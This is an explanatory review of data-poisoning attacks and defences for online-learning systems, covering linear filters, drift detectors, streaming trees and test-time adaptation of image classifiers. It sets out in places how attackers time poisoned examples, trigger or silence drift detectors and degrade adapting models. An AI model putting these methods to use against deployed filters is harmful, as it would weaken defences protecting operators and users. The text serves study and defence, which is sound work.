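A linear classifier multiplies each feature of a request x by a weight and adds up the results. If the total, θ·x, is positive, it treats the request as hostile. Let the label y be 1 for a hostile request and −1 for a legitimate one. Online gradient descent then updates the weights θ after each example:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t,x_t,y_t).$$

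Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of how badly the classifier did on the example, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. With logistic loss, a common choice, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,\frac{y_t\,x_t}{1+e^{\,y_t\,\theta_t\cdot x_t}}.$$

The weights always move in the direction of y·x. They hardly move if the classifier was confident of the right answer, and move furthest if it was confident of the wrong one.

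Suppose a filter uses a single feature, which is 1 for long requests and −1 for short ones. So far all attacks have been long and all legitimate requests short, and the filter has learned a weight of 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, another ordinary request of either kind raises the weight by only 0.06. The attacker then sends a short request, which the filter correctly labels as hostile before learning from it. The weight falls by 0.44, and it takes six ordinary requests to restore it. Six short attack requests in a row would make the weight negative. The filter would then drop every short request and accept every long one, for a combined error of 2 on the original kind of traffic.

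Wang and Chaudhuri point out that reversing both the features and the label of an example leaves its effect unchanged. Here, a short request labelled hostile has the same effect as a long request labelled legitimate. An attacker who can choose features freely therefore gains little from also choosing labels.

### When to strike

The best time to send a poisoned example depends on whether the attacker wants to damage only the final model or every model along the way. Wang and Chaudhuri tested both kinds of attacker on streams of 400 examples from four datasets, including one of spam. These attackers calculated how a change to any example would affect all later models, and they did better than attackers who ignored the order of the data or only flipped labels.

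When the learning rate stayed constant or fell slowly, attackers judged on the final model mostly changed examples near the end of the stream, where few later updates could undo the damage. Attackers judged throughout the stream tended to change examples near the beginning or spread their changes out. When the learning rate fell quickly, both kinds of attacker changed examples at the beginning. Under the fast schedule, the learning rate at the hundredth example is one hundredth of the rate at the first, compared with one tenth under the slow schedule.

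Filters with a quickly falling learning rate were also the easiest to poison. Operators may lower the rate to keep a filter stable, but this makes the filter depend heavily on the first examples it receives. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no model depends much on a few examples, such as averaging the weights over the second half of the stream so far, but they did not test this.

### Poisoning as a control problem

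These attackers know the whole stream in advance. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, removed that assumption by treating poisoning as a control problem in which future data are uncertain. At each step the attacker sees the current model and the next data point, and decides how much to alter the point. Each step adds one penalty for the size of the alteration and another for how far the model still is from the attacker's target. The attacker tries to keep the total penalty low over the whole attack, with later penalties counting slightly less.

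The attacker doesn't know what data will come next, so it guesses from the data it has already seen. It plans a series of alterations, carries out only the first, and plans again when the next point arrives.

In one simulation, the learner had to find the centres of two clusters of numbers, at −1 and 1. It started with estimates of −2 and 2, and the attacker tried to push them out to −3 and 3. The table gives the attacker's total cost over 500 steps.

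| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Makes no changes | 3,643 |
| Minimises the cost of the current step | 3,372 |
| Plans 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

The short-sighted attacker achieved only about 11% of the possible saving because one altered point hardly moves the model, so a large alteration never seemed worth its immediate cost. The planning attackers made large alterations early on and then needed only small ones to hold the model in place. (A greedy strategy works better against the centroid detector, but that attacker pays nothing for making its points unusual.)

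Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on ten real datasets. On each of them, the short-sighted attacker did little better than no attack. The planner matched the attacker who knew the future on all seven datasets where it could look 80 steps ahead, but not on the three where limited computing time allowed only 20.

They also proved a limit on how much an attacker loses by not knowing the true data distribution. But with the discount they used, the limit is informative only if the attacker's estimate of the distribution is off by less than about 1% in total, so the experiments are the better evidence. The attacker in these experiments could alter every point, including those from innocent sources, whereas someone flooding a server can add requests but can't change those of real users.

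### Preparing a model for a later blow

An attacker who degrades a model gradually gives the operator time to notice. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack that tries to keep accuracy steady until one final update. When a model takes a small step to reduce its loss on a new batch, its loss L on other data changes too:

$$L(\theta_{t+1})\approx L(\theta_t)-\eta\; g_{\text{other}}\cdot g_{\text{batch}},$$

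where each g is the gradient of the loss on that data. The two gradients normally point in similar directions, so learning from the batch helps with the other data as well. The attacker alters earlier batches so that the model reaches a state in which the gradients oppose each other for one particular batch, the trigger. Learning from the trigger then makes the model worse at everything else. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) notes that spreading the effect over many updates also avoids conspicuous changes to individual samples.

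In the best-known result, an image classifier still had 82% accuracy after 20,000 normal updates and another 1,000 under attack. One update on a trigger batch of 100 unaltered images then reduced its accuracy to 28%. Without the earlier attack, a poisoned batch reduced accuracy only from 83% to 72%. Even at 28%, the classifier did much better than the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

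That result comes from tests that capped the size of gradients. In Pang and colleagues' main online-learning tests, where the attacker could alter images only slightly, accuracy fell by 3 to 11 percentage points at the trigger. The preparation was also less well hidden. In the test with the largest drop from an unaltered trigger, accuracy had already fallen from 83% to 78% before the trigger arrived.

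Pang and colleagues argue that the damage happens too quickly for a monitor to intervene. A system that tests each new model before deploying it could still catch the harmful update. But rejecting that update would leave the prepared model in place, so the operator might have to restore a version from before the preparation began.

### What four standard defences remove

A defender can limit all these attacks by refusing to learn from some examples. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) analyses four such defences for a linear classifier with logistic loss. These defences check only an example's features and label, whereas Reject On Negative Impact measures the harm each example does. The attacker knows the defence, can insert examples anywhere in the stream, and wants to move the classifier to a particular target.

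| Defence | What it removes | Poisoning is fast if | Poisoning is impossible if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm limit | Examples whose features are too large overall | Always | Never |
| Labelling oracle | Labels chosen by the attacker; an annotator supplies them instead | Accepted examples, however small, can push straight towards the target | All accepted examples lie in a convex region that contains no such push |
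| Distance to centroid | Examples too far from the average of their class | The threshold exceeds the distance from zero to the nearer class average | The threshold is so strict that every accepted example pushes away from the target |
| Slab | Examples too far from their class average along the line joining the two averages | The accepted range includes zero | Every accepted example pushes away from the target along that line |

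The last three also limit the overall size of the features. "Fast" means that the number of poisoned examples needed to get within a distance δ of the target grows only with log(1/δ), so each tenfold gain in precision takes about the same number of extra examples. The length of the clean history doesn't matter, because the learning rate is constant and the influence of earlier examples gradually fades. Between the two conditions in the table, poisoning can be anything from fast to impossible, depending on the details.

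The norm limit always fails because it restricts how far each example can move the classifier, but not in which direction. A stricter limit makes the attacker send more examples, but it also removes clean ones.

The distance and slab defences can do better because they take the class averages from trusted data and never update them, whereas the centroid detector learned its centre from the traffic it was filtering. Suppose that hostile requests average 2 on one useful feature and legitimate ones average −2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A slab that accepts examples within 1.5 of their class average keeps about 87% of clean data. On this feature, every accepted hostile example lies between 0.5 and 3.5, and every accepted legitimate one between −3.5 and −0.5. Each update moves the weights in the direction of y·x, so every accepted example increases the weight on the useful feature. The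 attacker can't make that weight negative, no matter how many examples it sends.

If the averages are 0.5 and −0.5, the slab has to reject any point more than 0.5 from its class average to give the same protection, so only 38% of clean data passes. This is one reason well-separated classes are easier to defend.

Suppose the data also has 100 uninformative features that vary at random, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean example is then about 10 units from its class average. The distance defence would need a threshold of at least about 10 to keep it, but zero is only 2 units from each average, so poisoning would be fast. The extra features don't affect the slab, which works as before.

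The slab doesn't stop the attacker from adding weight to those useless features, which would make the classifier's decisions noisier. But as long as the useful weight stays positive and the other features have the same distribution in both classes, the classifier is at least as likely to drop a hostile request as a legitimate one, so its combined error can't exceed 1. The attacker could push the error above 1 only by combining poisoning with evasion, crafting requests that exploit the extra weights.

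### A race between poisoning and learning

Clean examples keep arriving during an attack and can repair the damage. Wang and colleagues give two cases that show how much this helps. In both, the defence is a norm limit, and the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

In the easy task, the input is either 1 or −1 and the label has the same sign. Each clean example contains everything there is to learn, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of clean examples. The hard task has 10,000 features, and each clean example involves only one. The attacker can then, with probability above 99%, cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. A clean example changes one weight by at most the learning rate, which is 1 here, while a poisoned example can change all 10,000 weights by up to 0.01 each, for a total of 100.

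With equal numbers of hostile and legitimate examples, the combined error is twice the overall error rate. The combined error is therefore at most 0.2 in the easy task and at least 1 in the hard task. In the hard task, the poisoned classifier does no better than random dropping, even though only about 9% of the data is hostile.

Wang and colleagues also tested three of the defences on real data, leaving out the labelling oracle because they had no suitable way to simulate the annotator. When they judged only the final model, the slab was the strongest defence and could resist poisoning while keeping 70% to 80% of clean examples. The predicted boundaries between fast and impossible poisoning were roughly right.

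They then poisoned 10% of the stream and counted errors throughout. The attacks did the least damage on a breast cancer dataset with nine features and the most on a film review dataset with 100, where attacks on weakly defended classifiers caused more errors than there were poisoned examples. Two image datasets with 784 features fell in between, so the number of features alone doesn't determine how hard a task is to defend. The slab was the best defence on every dataset. Most of the lowest error rates came from thresholds that kept 70% or 90% of clean examples, since stricter thresholds removed too much useful data.

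### A limit on long-run harm

A defence that stops known attacks may fail against a better one. A certificate is a proof that no attack of a given kind can do more than a certain amount of harm. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, say that earlier certificates covered only attackers who choose their poison before training begins. Their certificate covers an attacker who watches the model's whole history and responds to it.

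In their setting, each data point is hostile with probability ε and otherwise comes from the clean distribution. The attacker can choose any hostile point z from a permitted set. Write h(θ) for the harm done by a model θ, and θ′ for the next model. For any function λ that assigns a number to each model, the long-run average harm is at most

$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\Big(h(\theta)+\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')]-\lambda(\theta)\Big).$$

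This limit holds because the changes in λ over a long run add up to its final value minus its initial value, so their average is close to zero if λ stays bounded. Adding these changes to the harm therefore leaves its long-run average the same. The harm plus the change in λ can't exceed its maximum at any step, so the long-run average harm can't exceed that maximum either. Every choice of λ gives a valid limit, and the defender looks for the one that gives the lowest limit. In optimisation theory, this search is the dual of the attacker's search for the most harmful strategy.

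A running mean shows how this works. Suppose a system estimates a typical value by moving a little towards each new data point, with regularisation of strength s pulling the estimate back towards zero:

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta-\eta s)\,\theta_t+\eta z_t.$$

If the true mean is m and the attacker always sends the value B, the estimate's long-run expected value is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)m+\varepsilon B}{1+s}.$$

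Now suppose the harm is the estimate itself, so the attacker wants it as high as possible, and let B be the highest value the system accepts. Choosing λ(θ) = θ/(η(1 + s)) cancels θ from the certificate and leaves the same expression. So no attacker can push the average higher than one who sends B every time, and in this case an attacker gains nothing by watching the model.

With B = 10 and ε = 0.05, the results are:

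| True mean | s | Estimate without attack | Estimate under attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.15 | 1.85 |

Regularisation halves both the effect of the poison and the true value, so it helps when the true value is close to zero and otherwise does more harm than the attack. Bose and colleagues choose such settings by balancing performance on clean data against the certificate, using a collection of similar problems. Their method works only if the operator has such a collection.

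The experiments on estimating a mean used added random noise as the defence instead of regularisation, and the reported results were much better than with no defence. This is surprising, because the update is linear and harm was measured by squared error. Under those conditions, independent noise that averages zero can't reduce the harm from the best possible attacker, and in the published certificate noise only increases the limit. The benefit therefore probably depends on the simulated attacker.

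They also tested linear classifiers that distinguish pairs of image classes, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. They tried two gradient-based attacks and one that flipped labels, and none did more harm than the certificate allowed. They also certified a simple model that learns from human ratings of a language model's answers, and found that poor settings left it vulnerable.

The classifier certificate limits hinge loss, which is at least 1 whenever the classifier is wrong, so it limits the error rate too. If the two classes are equally common, a certificate below 0.5 guarantees a long-run average combined error below 1. But this guarantee doesn't cover the first minutes of an attack, before the long-run average applies. So far, computing certificates is practical only for means and linear classifiers, and Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

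### Attacks spread over many tasks

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) ask which attacks a model can recover from if it keeps learning indefinitely. Their model learns from a series of tasks, each with its own batch of data, and regularisation keeps it close to its previous version. They count a defence as successful if the model's error tends to zero as the number of tasks grows.

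Whether a poisoned filter does worse than random dropping depends on how often the attacker attacks, how large each attack is, and whether the poison shifts the data in a consistent direction or only adds noise that averages to zero.

| Poisoned tasks | Type of poison | Size of each attack | Can the error reach zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | Shift or noise | Any | Yes, by detecting and discarding them |
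| A fixed proportion | Noise only | Grows more slowly than the number of tasks | Yes |
| A fixed proportion | Noise only | Grows at least as fast as the number of tasks | Not guaranteed |
| A fixed proportion | Shift | Any | Not guaranteed |

In this theory, an attacker counts as frequent if they poison 1% of tasks forever, but not if they poison 1,000 tasks and then stop.

Hu and Duan's impossibility proof uses a simple learner that estimates a single number. Each new estimate is a weighted average of the previous estimate and the new data. If the attacker shifts the data by the same amount in every task, the estimate ends up wrong by that amount, unless the learner gives new data so little weight that the initial estimate always keeps some influence. Noise is less harmful because averaging over T tasks can divide its variance by T. But if the variance of each attack grows in proportion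 to T, averaging over more tasks no longer reduces the variance of the estimate.

In the proof, the attacker poisons every task, but poisoning a smaller proportion can also keep the error from reaching zero. If the attacker shifts one task in ten, a plain running average stays wrong by a tenth of the shift. The result applies only to learners that use this kind of regularisation, so it doesn't rule out defences based on medians or trusted data.

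Hu and Duan defend against a fixed number of attacks by comparing each model update with the one before it. A large update might come from a poisoned task, or from a clean task that is correcting earlier poison. Their method removes the influence of older updates from the comparison, and if the result is still unusually large, it discards the latest two updates. For linear regression with poisoned labels, K poisoned tasks out of T add error at most proportional to K²/T.

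They tested the method on two image collections, each divided into 100 tasks, and randomly chose ten tasks to poison. The method detected every attack. On one collection, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model.

When the attacker adds noise to most tasks, discarding those tasks would leave almost nothing to learn from. Hu and Duan instead strengthen the regularisation for the features through which noise would do most damage. In their tests, this approach learned faster and lost less accuracy than two standard methods. One of those, which stores old examples and retrains on them, resisted occasional shifts fairly well but did worst under frequent noise.

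A shifting flood fits poorly with the cases that Hu and Duan can defend, because the attacker can send hostile traffic in every interval and bias it consistently. Even a flood that could be defended against might end before a guarantee about large numbers of tasks became useful.

### When most of the traffic is hostile

No filter is guaranteed to do better than random dropping if the attacker supplies and labels half of the examples and the defender has no trusted data. Suppose long requests are labelled hostile in half of the examples, and short requests are labelled hostile in the other half. The defender can't tell which half came from the attacker, because the data would be the same whichever half the attacker supplied.

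Suppose a filter drops long requests with probability p and short ones with probability q. Its combined error, the fraction of hostile requests it admits plus the fraction of legitimate requests it drops, is 1 − p + q if the long requests are hostile and 1 − q + p if the short ones are. These add up to 2, so the error is at least 1 in one of the two cases. Random dropping, with p = q, gives exactly 1 in both, which is the best possible guarantee. An attacker who controls more than half of the examples can create the same uncertainty about which requests are hostile, and use the remaining examples to add equal numbers of each kind.

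Bose and colleagues' certificate still holds when most data is hostile, but becomes too weak to be useful. In a flood at ten times the normal rate, 91% of the traffic is hostile. If the running mean learns from all of it, the shift in the example with a true mean of 0 rises from 0.5 to 9.1. Regularisation strong enough to bring the shift back to 0.5 would also shrink the estimate for a true mean of 4 to about 0.22, even without an attack.

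The attacker's influence depends on its share of the training data, which can be much smaller than its share of the traffic. If the filter trains on nine trusted examples for every live one, the attacker supplies only about 9% of the training data during such a flood, and the shift falls to 0.91. But real users' current requests then make up less than 1% of the training data, so if their behaviour has changed since the operator collected the trusted examples, the filter will adapt very little.

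The slab can offer a stronger guarantee. Under the conditions for impossibility, no number of poisoned examples can move the classifier to the attacker's target, even if 91% of traffic is hostile. This guarantee depends on trusted class averages and on hostile and legitimate traffic staying well separated. If the attacker starts sending requests that resemble legitimate ones, the slab keeps them out of the training data, and the filter can't learn to recognise the new attack.

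## Models that adapt when their inputs appear to change

While the slab defence excludes unfamiliar data, many systems update their models in response to it. This helps them keep up with real changes, but an attacker can fake a change or hide a real one.

### Trees that grow with the traffic

Classifiers for device traffic often have to learn from each request once and then discard it. Many of them use decision trees, which classify a request by a series of tests, such as whether it is longer than 500 bytes.

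A Hoeffding tree adds its questions gradually. It counts how well each possible question would separate the labelled requests it has seen, on a scale from 0 to 1 when there are two classes. It adds the best question once its lead over the runner-up exceeds

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where n is the number of requests counted and δ is the accepted chance of choosing wrongly. If δ is one in ten million, a question with a lead of 0.2 needs about 200 requests, and one with a lead of 0.09 needs about 1,000.

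A basic Hoeffding tree chooses each question using a calculation that assumes all the requests come from the same distribution. An attacker who supplies many of the requests can make the tree choose a misleading question, which it never removes. A Hoeffding adaptive tree monitors the errors in each branch and replaces a branch that becomes less accurate. Ensembles combine the votes of many trees. Leveraging bagging randomly weights the requests differently for each tree, while adaptive random forests and streaming random patches also limit which features each tree can use.

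### How to set off a drift detector, or keep it quiet

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes how a drift detector usually works with a classifier. When the detector gives a warning, the system starts saving recent examples and trains a new classifier on them. If the detector then signals drift, the new classifier replaces the old one.

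The Drift Detection Method (DDM), one of the oldest and most popular detectors, tracks the classifier's error rate. Suppose a filter has made 50 mistakes in 1,000 requests and learns the correct label soon after each decision. Its error rate is 5%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. DDM normally warns when the error rate plus its standard deviation is two standard deviations above the lowest past rate, and signals drift at three.

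An attacker who knows how to fool the filter can then cause a warning with seven requests in a row and a drift signal with fourteen. The new classifier would learn from only the last eight requests, all sent by the attacker, and the filter would lose what it had learned from 1,000 requests.

The operator could raise the threshold, but the detector would then be slower to notice real changes.

| Threshold for drift | Mistakes in a row that set it off | Requests before it notices errors rising to 20% | Requests before it notices errors rising to 10% |
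|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 14 | about 100 | about 400 |
| 10 standard deviations | 67 | about 700 | never notices |

An attacker can also hide a real change. In a flood at ten times the normal traffic, a filter might classify the whole flood correctly but misclassify half of real users' requests because their behaviour has changed. Its overall error rate would be 4.5%, a lower rate than before the attack, so DDM would not signal a change. An operator could avoid this by tracking errors on legitimate and hostile requests separately, but would need reliable labels for both.

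### Telling hostile drift from real drift

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish poison scattered through a stream from poison that forms a coherent pattern. They argue that scattered poison mainly slows adaptation to real changes, while a coherent pattern can also make the system detect a change that has not happened. If the system pays experts to label a few examples, the false change also wastes the labelling budget, because the new examples look especially informative.

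Their own detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct labelled examples. It tracks the trend in reconstruction error over small batches and signals drift when the earlier trend no longer helps to predict the later one. Two additions protect it from poisoning. One limits the influence of extreme examples on training, and the other models noise in the inputs and switches off any inputs that seem corrupted.

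They compared it with five existing detectors on 12 streams, always using a Hoeffding adaptive tree of the same kind as the classifier. In one attack, they gave wrong labels to 5% to 25% of the examples at random. In the other, they inserted between 10 and 100 artificial patterns of 250 examples each. The inserted patterns did more damage than the random wrong labels, although 100 patterns make up only 2.5% of a stream with a million examples.

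Korycki and Krawczyk's robustness scores don't match their published formula. The formula measures the share of performance lost, so lower should be better, but they treat higher scores as better. It also averages over the five attack levels twice, so it can't give more than 0.2, yet the reported scores go up to 0.95. The scores make the most sense as the average share of accuracy that the classifier kept.

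On a stream of network intrusions, the best existing detector scored 0.69 against scattered poison and 0.47 against coherent patterns. The new detector scored 0.83 and 0.76. Limiting extreme examples helped more against scattered poison, and the noise model helped more against coherent patterns.

Korycki and Krawczyk say that coherent patterns eventually made every existing detector do worse than random guessing, but they show this in graphs without exact figures. If their scores are shares of accuracy kept, the existing detectors averaged at most 26% accuracy on one two-class stream, where a coin toss would be right half the time. But at most 0.26% of that stream was poisoned, and it's hard to see how so little could mislead a classifier for so long. The scores may mainly describe the periods around each attack. The study also didn't test a frozen classifier, so it doesn't show whether adapting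 was worse than not adapting.

Korycki and Krawczyk didn't test their new detector against an attacker who knew how it worked, and they assume that hostile examples are usually a small part of the stream. During a large flood, the detector might learn to reconstruct the attack and treat real users' requests as noise.

### Internet of Things traffic with every label wrong

In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested poisoning on traffic from Internet of Things devices, such as connected cameras and thermostats. They used automated machine learning to handle steps such as preparing the data and choosing a model. Their five learners were the two kinds of Hoeffding tree and the three ensembles described above.

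One attack replaced correct labels with wrong ones. The other left the labels unchanged and added random noise to each feature, up to 10% of that feature's range. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attack altered, so a rate of 1.0 means all of them.

The defence was adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand an attack by training it on examples of that attack. After any poisoning, the system made extra examples with the same attack method and trained on both sets. Nwokoye and colleagues do not mention setting aside clean labels for the defence, and the attacker did not adapt to the defence.

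At a poisoning rate of 1.0, the best defended models had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.904 against wrong labels and 0.933 against noise. The published figures are consistent with a two-class test in which 94.2% of the examples belong to one class, and an F1 score that weights each class by its size. On such a test, a model that always chose the larger class would score 0.914, which is exactly what three of the five learners scored before any poisoning.

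A filter that gives every request the same answer has a combined error of 1, whichever class is hostile. The table shows combined errors calculated from the published accuracy, precision and F1.

| Model and training data | F1 | Combined error |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree, no poisoning | 0.914 | 1.00 |
| Leveraging bagging, no poisoning | 0.911 | 0.58 |
| Streaming random patches, 40% of labels wrong | 0.391 | 1.05 |
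| Streaming random patches, all labels wrong | 0.049 | about 1.4 |
| Streaming random patches, all labels wrong, defended | 0.904 | 0.90 |
| Leveraging bagging, all examples noisy | 0.937 | 0.67 |
| Leveraging bagging, all examples noisy, defended | 0.933 | 0.68 |

The F1 scores don't show how much the models differ as filters. Without poisoning, leveraging bagging scores slightly below the Hoeffding tree but is a much better filter. The defended model with a score of 0.904 does slightly better than random dropping, although it scores lower than a model that ignores its input.

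The defence itself may explain how any model did better than random when all its training labels were wrong. With two classes, flipping a wrong label makes it correct. If the defence made its extra examples from the poisoned ones, as the description suggests, half of the training labels were correct again. Without an attack, the same procedure would make half of the labels wrong. The drop in the F1 of streaming random patches from 0.911 to 0.124 when the defence was used on unpoisoned data is consistent with this. An operator who doesn't know whether an attack is under way couldn't safely use such a defence.

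The noise results provide little evidence about the defence, since leveraging bagging did just as well without it. The noise was also a weak attack. When it affected 40% of the examples, the adaptive random forest's F1 rose from 0.914 to 0.980, and its combined error fell from 1.00 to about 0.25. An attacker who chose the changes to mislead the model could probably do more harm.

Nwokoye and colleagues also ran several drift detectors. On the undefended Hoeffding tree, the most sensitive detector signalled drift 13 times without poisoning, 13 times with 40% of labels wrong and 10 times with all of them wrong, so an attack could not be detected from the number of signals. They report that no signal coincided with a wrongly labelled example. That is impossible for signals during training when every training label is wrong, so they must have compared the signals with something else.

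Like Korycki and Krawczyk, they didn't include a frozen model for comparison.

### Image classifiers that adjust to each batch

An image classifier trained on clear photographs may do badly in fog. Test-time adaptation lets it adjust to the new images while it is in use, without needing labels for them.

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract an average from each internal feature and divide the result by a standard deviation. A frozen model uses averages and standard deviations from its training data, but an adapting model can calculate them from the current batch of images. This may cancel out the effect of fog in the images, but it also means that one user's images affect the results for other users' images in the same batch.

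Suppose a feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across 200 images, and an attacker replaces ten of them with images whose value is 20. The average rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4.5. A clean image with a value of 2 then gets a normalised value of 0.22, so the model may miss a feature that would normally stand out. The same attack would move the median by only about 0.07, which is why a defence called MedBN uses medians.

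The other method makes the model's predictions more confident. If the model assigns an image a 60% probability of showing a cat and 40% of showing a dog, a small update to its weights moves the prediction further towards "cat". This helps if the first prediction was right but strengthens the mistake if it was wrong, as self-assigned labels can in the iterative flood classifier. Unlike the batch averages, the weight changes also remain after the batch has gone.

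Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, tested an attacker who knew the model's current weights and could see the other images in the batch. By controlling ten of the 200 images in a batch, the attacker made the model give a chosen wrong answer for a chosen image the attacker did not control in more than 92% of attempts. These tests used ImageNet-C, a collection of images in 1,000 classes with artificial fog, noise and other corruptions.

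The attacker could also raise the error rate for everyone. On ImageNet-C, controlling 10% of the images raised the error of TENT, a standard adaptation method that makes predictions more confident, from 45% to 75%. This is still well below the 99.9% error expected from guessing at random among 1,000 classes.

Wu and colleagues cut the success rate of targeted attacks by about 50% for a standard model, with little loss of accuracy. They did this by mixing the batch averages with those from training, and by using only the training averages in some of the later layers. But they warn that an attacker with more images could still succeed.

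### An attacker who sees less

Few attackers could see other users' images or the weights of a model that changes with every batch. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) gave their attacker only the original model, which might be public, and the answers to its own queries. The attacker used those answers to maintain a rough copy of the changing model, then used the copy to design its images.

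The poisoned images also arrived in separate batches from the innocent ones, so the attack had to work by changing what the model learned. This made Wu and colleagues' method much weaker. Although the attacker supplied half of all the images, an adapted version of the method raised TENT's error on ImageNet-C by only 4 percentage points, compared with the earlier rise of 30 points. The two studies used different levels of corruption, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

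Su and colleagues also designed stronger attacks. One uses images that leave the model uncertain between wrong answers, which causes large updates. Another uses images that the model classifies confidently but wrongly, spread across the classes so that no single answer becomes suspiciously common.

The table shows each method's error rate on innocent images under the attack that harms it most. The attacker supplies half of the data, in evenly spaced batches. EATA skips images that the model is uncertain about, and ROID keeps mixing the adapted weights with the original ones. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain corrupted images in 10 and 100 classes.

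| Images and method | Frozen model | Adapted, no attack | Adapted, attacked | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, TENT | 44% | 20% | 74% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10-C, EATA | 44% | 18% | 45% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10-C, ROID | 44% | 16% | 19% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100-C, TENT | 46% | 60% | 92% | 99% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ROID | 46% | 29% | 32% | 99% |
| ImageNet-C, TENT | 82% | 63% | 78% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet-C, ROID | 82% | 53% | 60% | 99.9% |

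None of these models did worse than guessing, though TENT came close on CIFAR-100-C. The frozen model is a more useful baseline for an operator, who can turn adaptation off but would never choose to guess. On CIFAR-10-C, TENT did much better than the frozen model without poisoning but much worse with it. On ImageNet-C, TENT made fewer errors than the frozen model even when poisoned.

TENT did worse than the frozen model on CIFAR-100-C even without an attack, and one of the older attacks reduced TENT's error on that dataset from 60% to 34%. So an operator who finds that an adapting model has become less accurate than its frozen copy can't conclude from this alone that someone poisoned it.

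The harm also grows with the attacker's share of the images. On CIFAR-10-C, the most harmful attack on TENT produced 39% error when the attacker supplied a tenth of the images and 62% when it supplied a fifth. Adaptation therefore stopped being worthwhile somewhere between those shares.

However, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, almost ten times as much as in the nearly invisible version of Wu and colleagues' attack. Su and colleagues argue that the heavy corruption in the test images makes such changes less noticeable, but the changes may be easier to notice in ordinary photographs.

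### Which defences held

Su and colleagues added defences one at a time to a model that adapts by making its predictions more confident. The table gives the model's error on CIFAR-10-C, where the frozen model's error was 44%.

| Defences | Confident wrong images | Uncertain images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 74% |
| Skip uncertain images | 46% | 36% |
| Also require similar answers for altered copies of an image | 24% | 20% |
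| Also use a slowly changing average of past weights | 20% | 20% |

Skipping uncertain images isn't enough, because an attacker can send images that the model is confidently wrong about. The full set of defences brought the error back to about what TENT had without an attack. But Su and colleagues used two attacks and did not redesign them for each defence.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents SAFER, a newer defence that makes randomly altered copies of each image. It held up against attacks designed on a different model, including a stronger standard attack, but its protection collapsed when the researchers designed an attack that took the random alterations into account. Su and colleagues' combination also relies partly on altered copies, so its error rates might not stay low against an attacker who knows about them.

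The timing of updates can also help an attacker. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) found that even a small share of poisoned images, spread evenly through the stream, could significantly reduce a model's performance. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) studied devices that adapt separately and then combine their models, and found that combining more often made the poisoning more effective. An attacker with full access did the most damage, but one working from a substitute model also succeeded.

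*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes a narrower attack, meant to make the model misclassify only images with a particular trigger while its other predictions look normal. The attack might not show up in average error rates, as with a focused attack on a spam filter.
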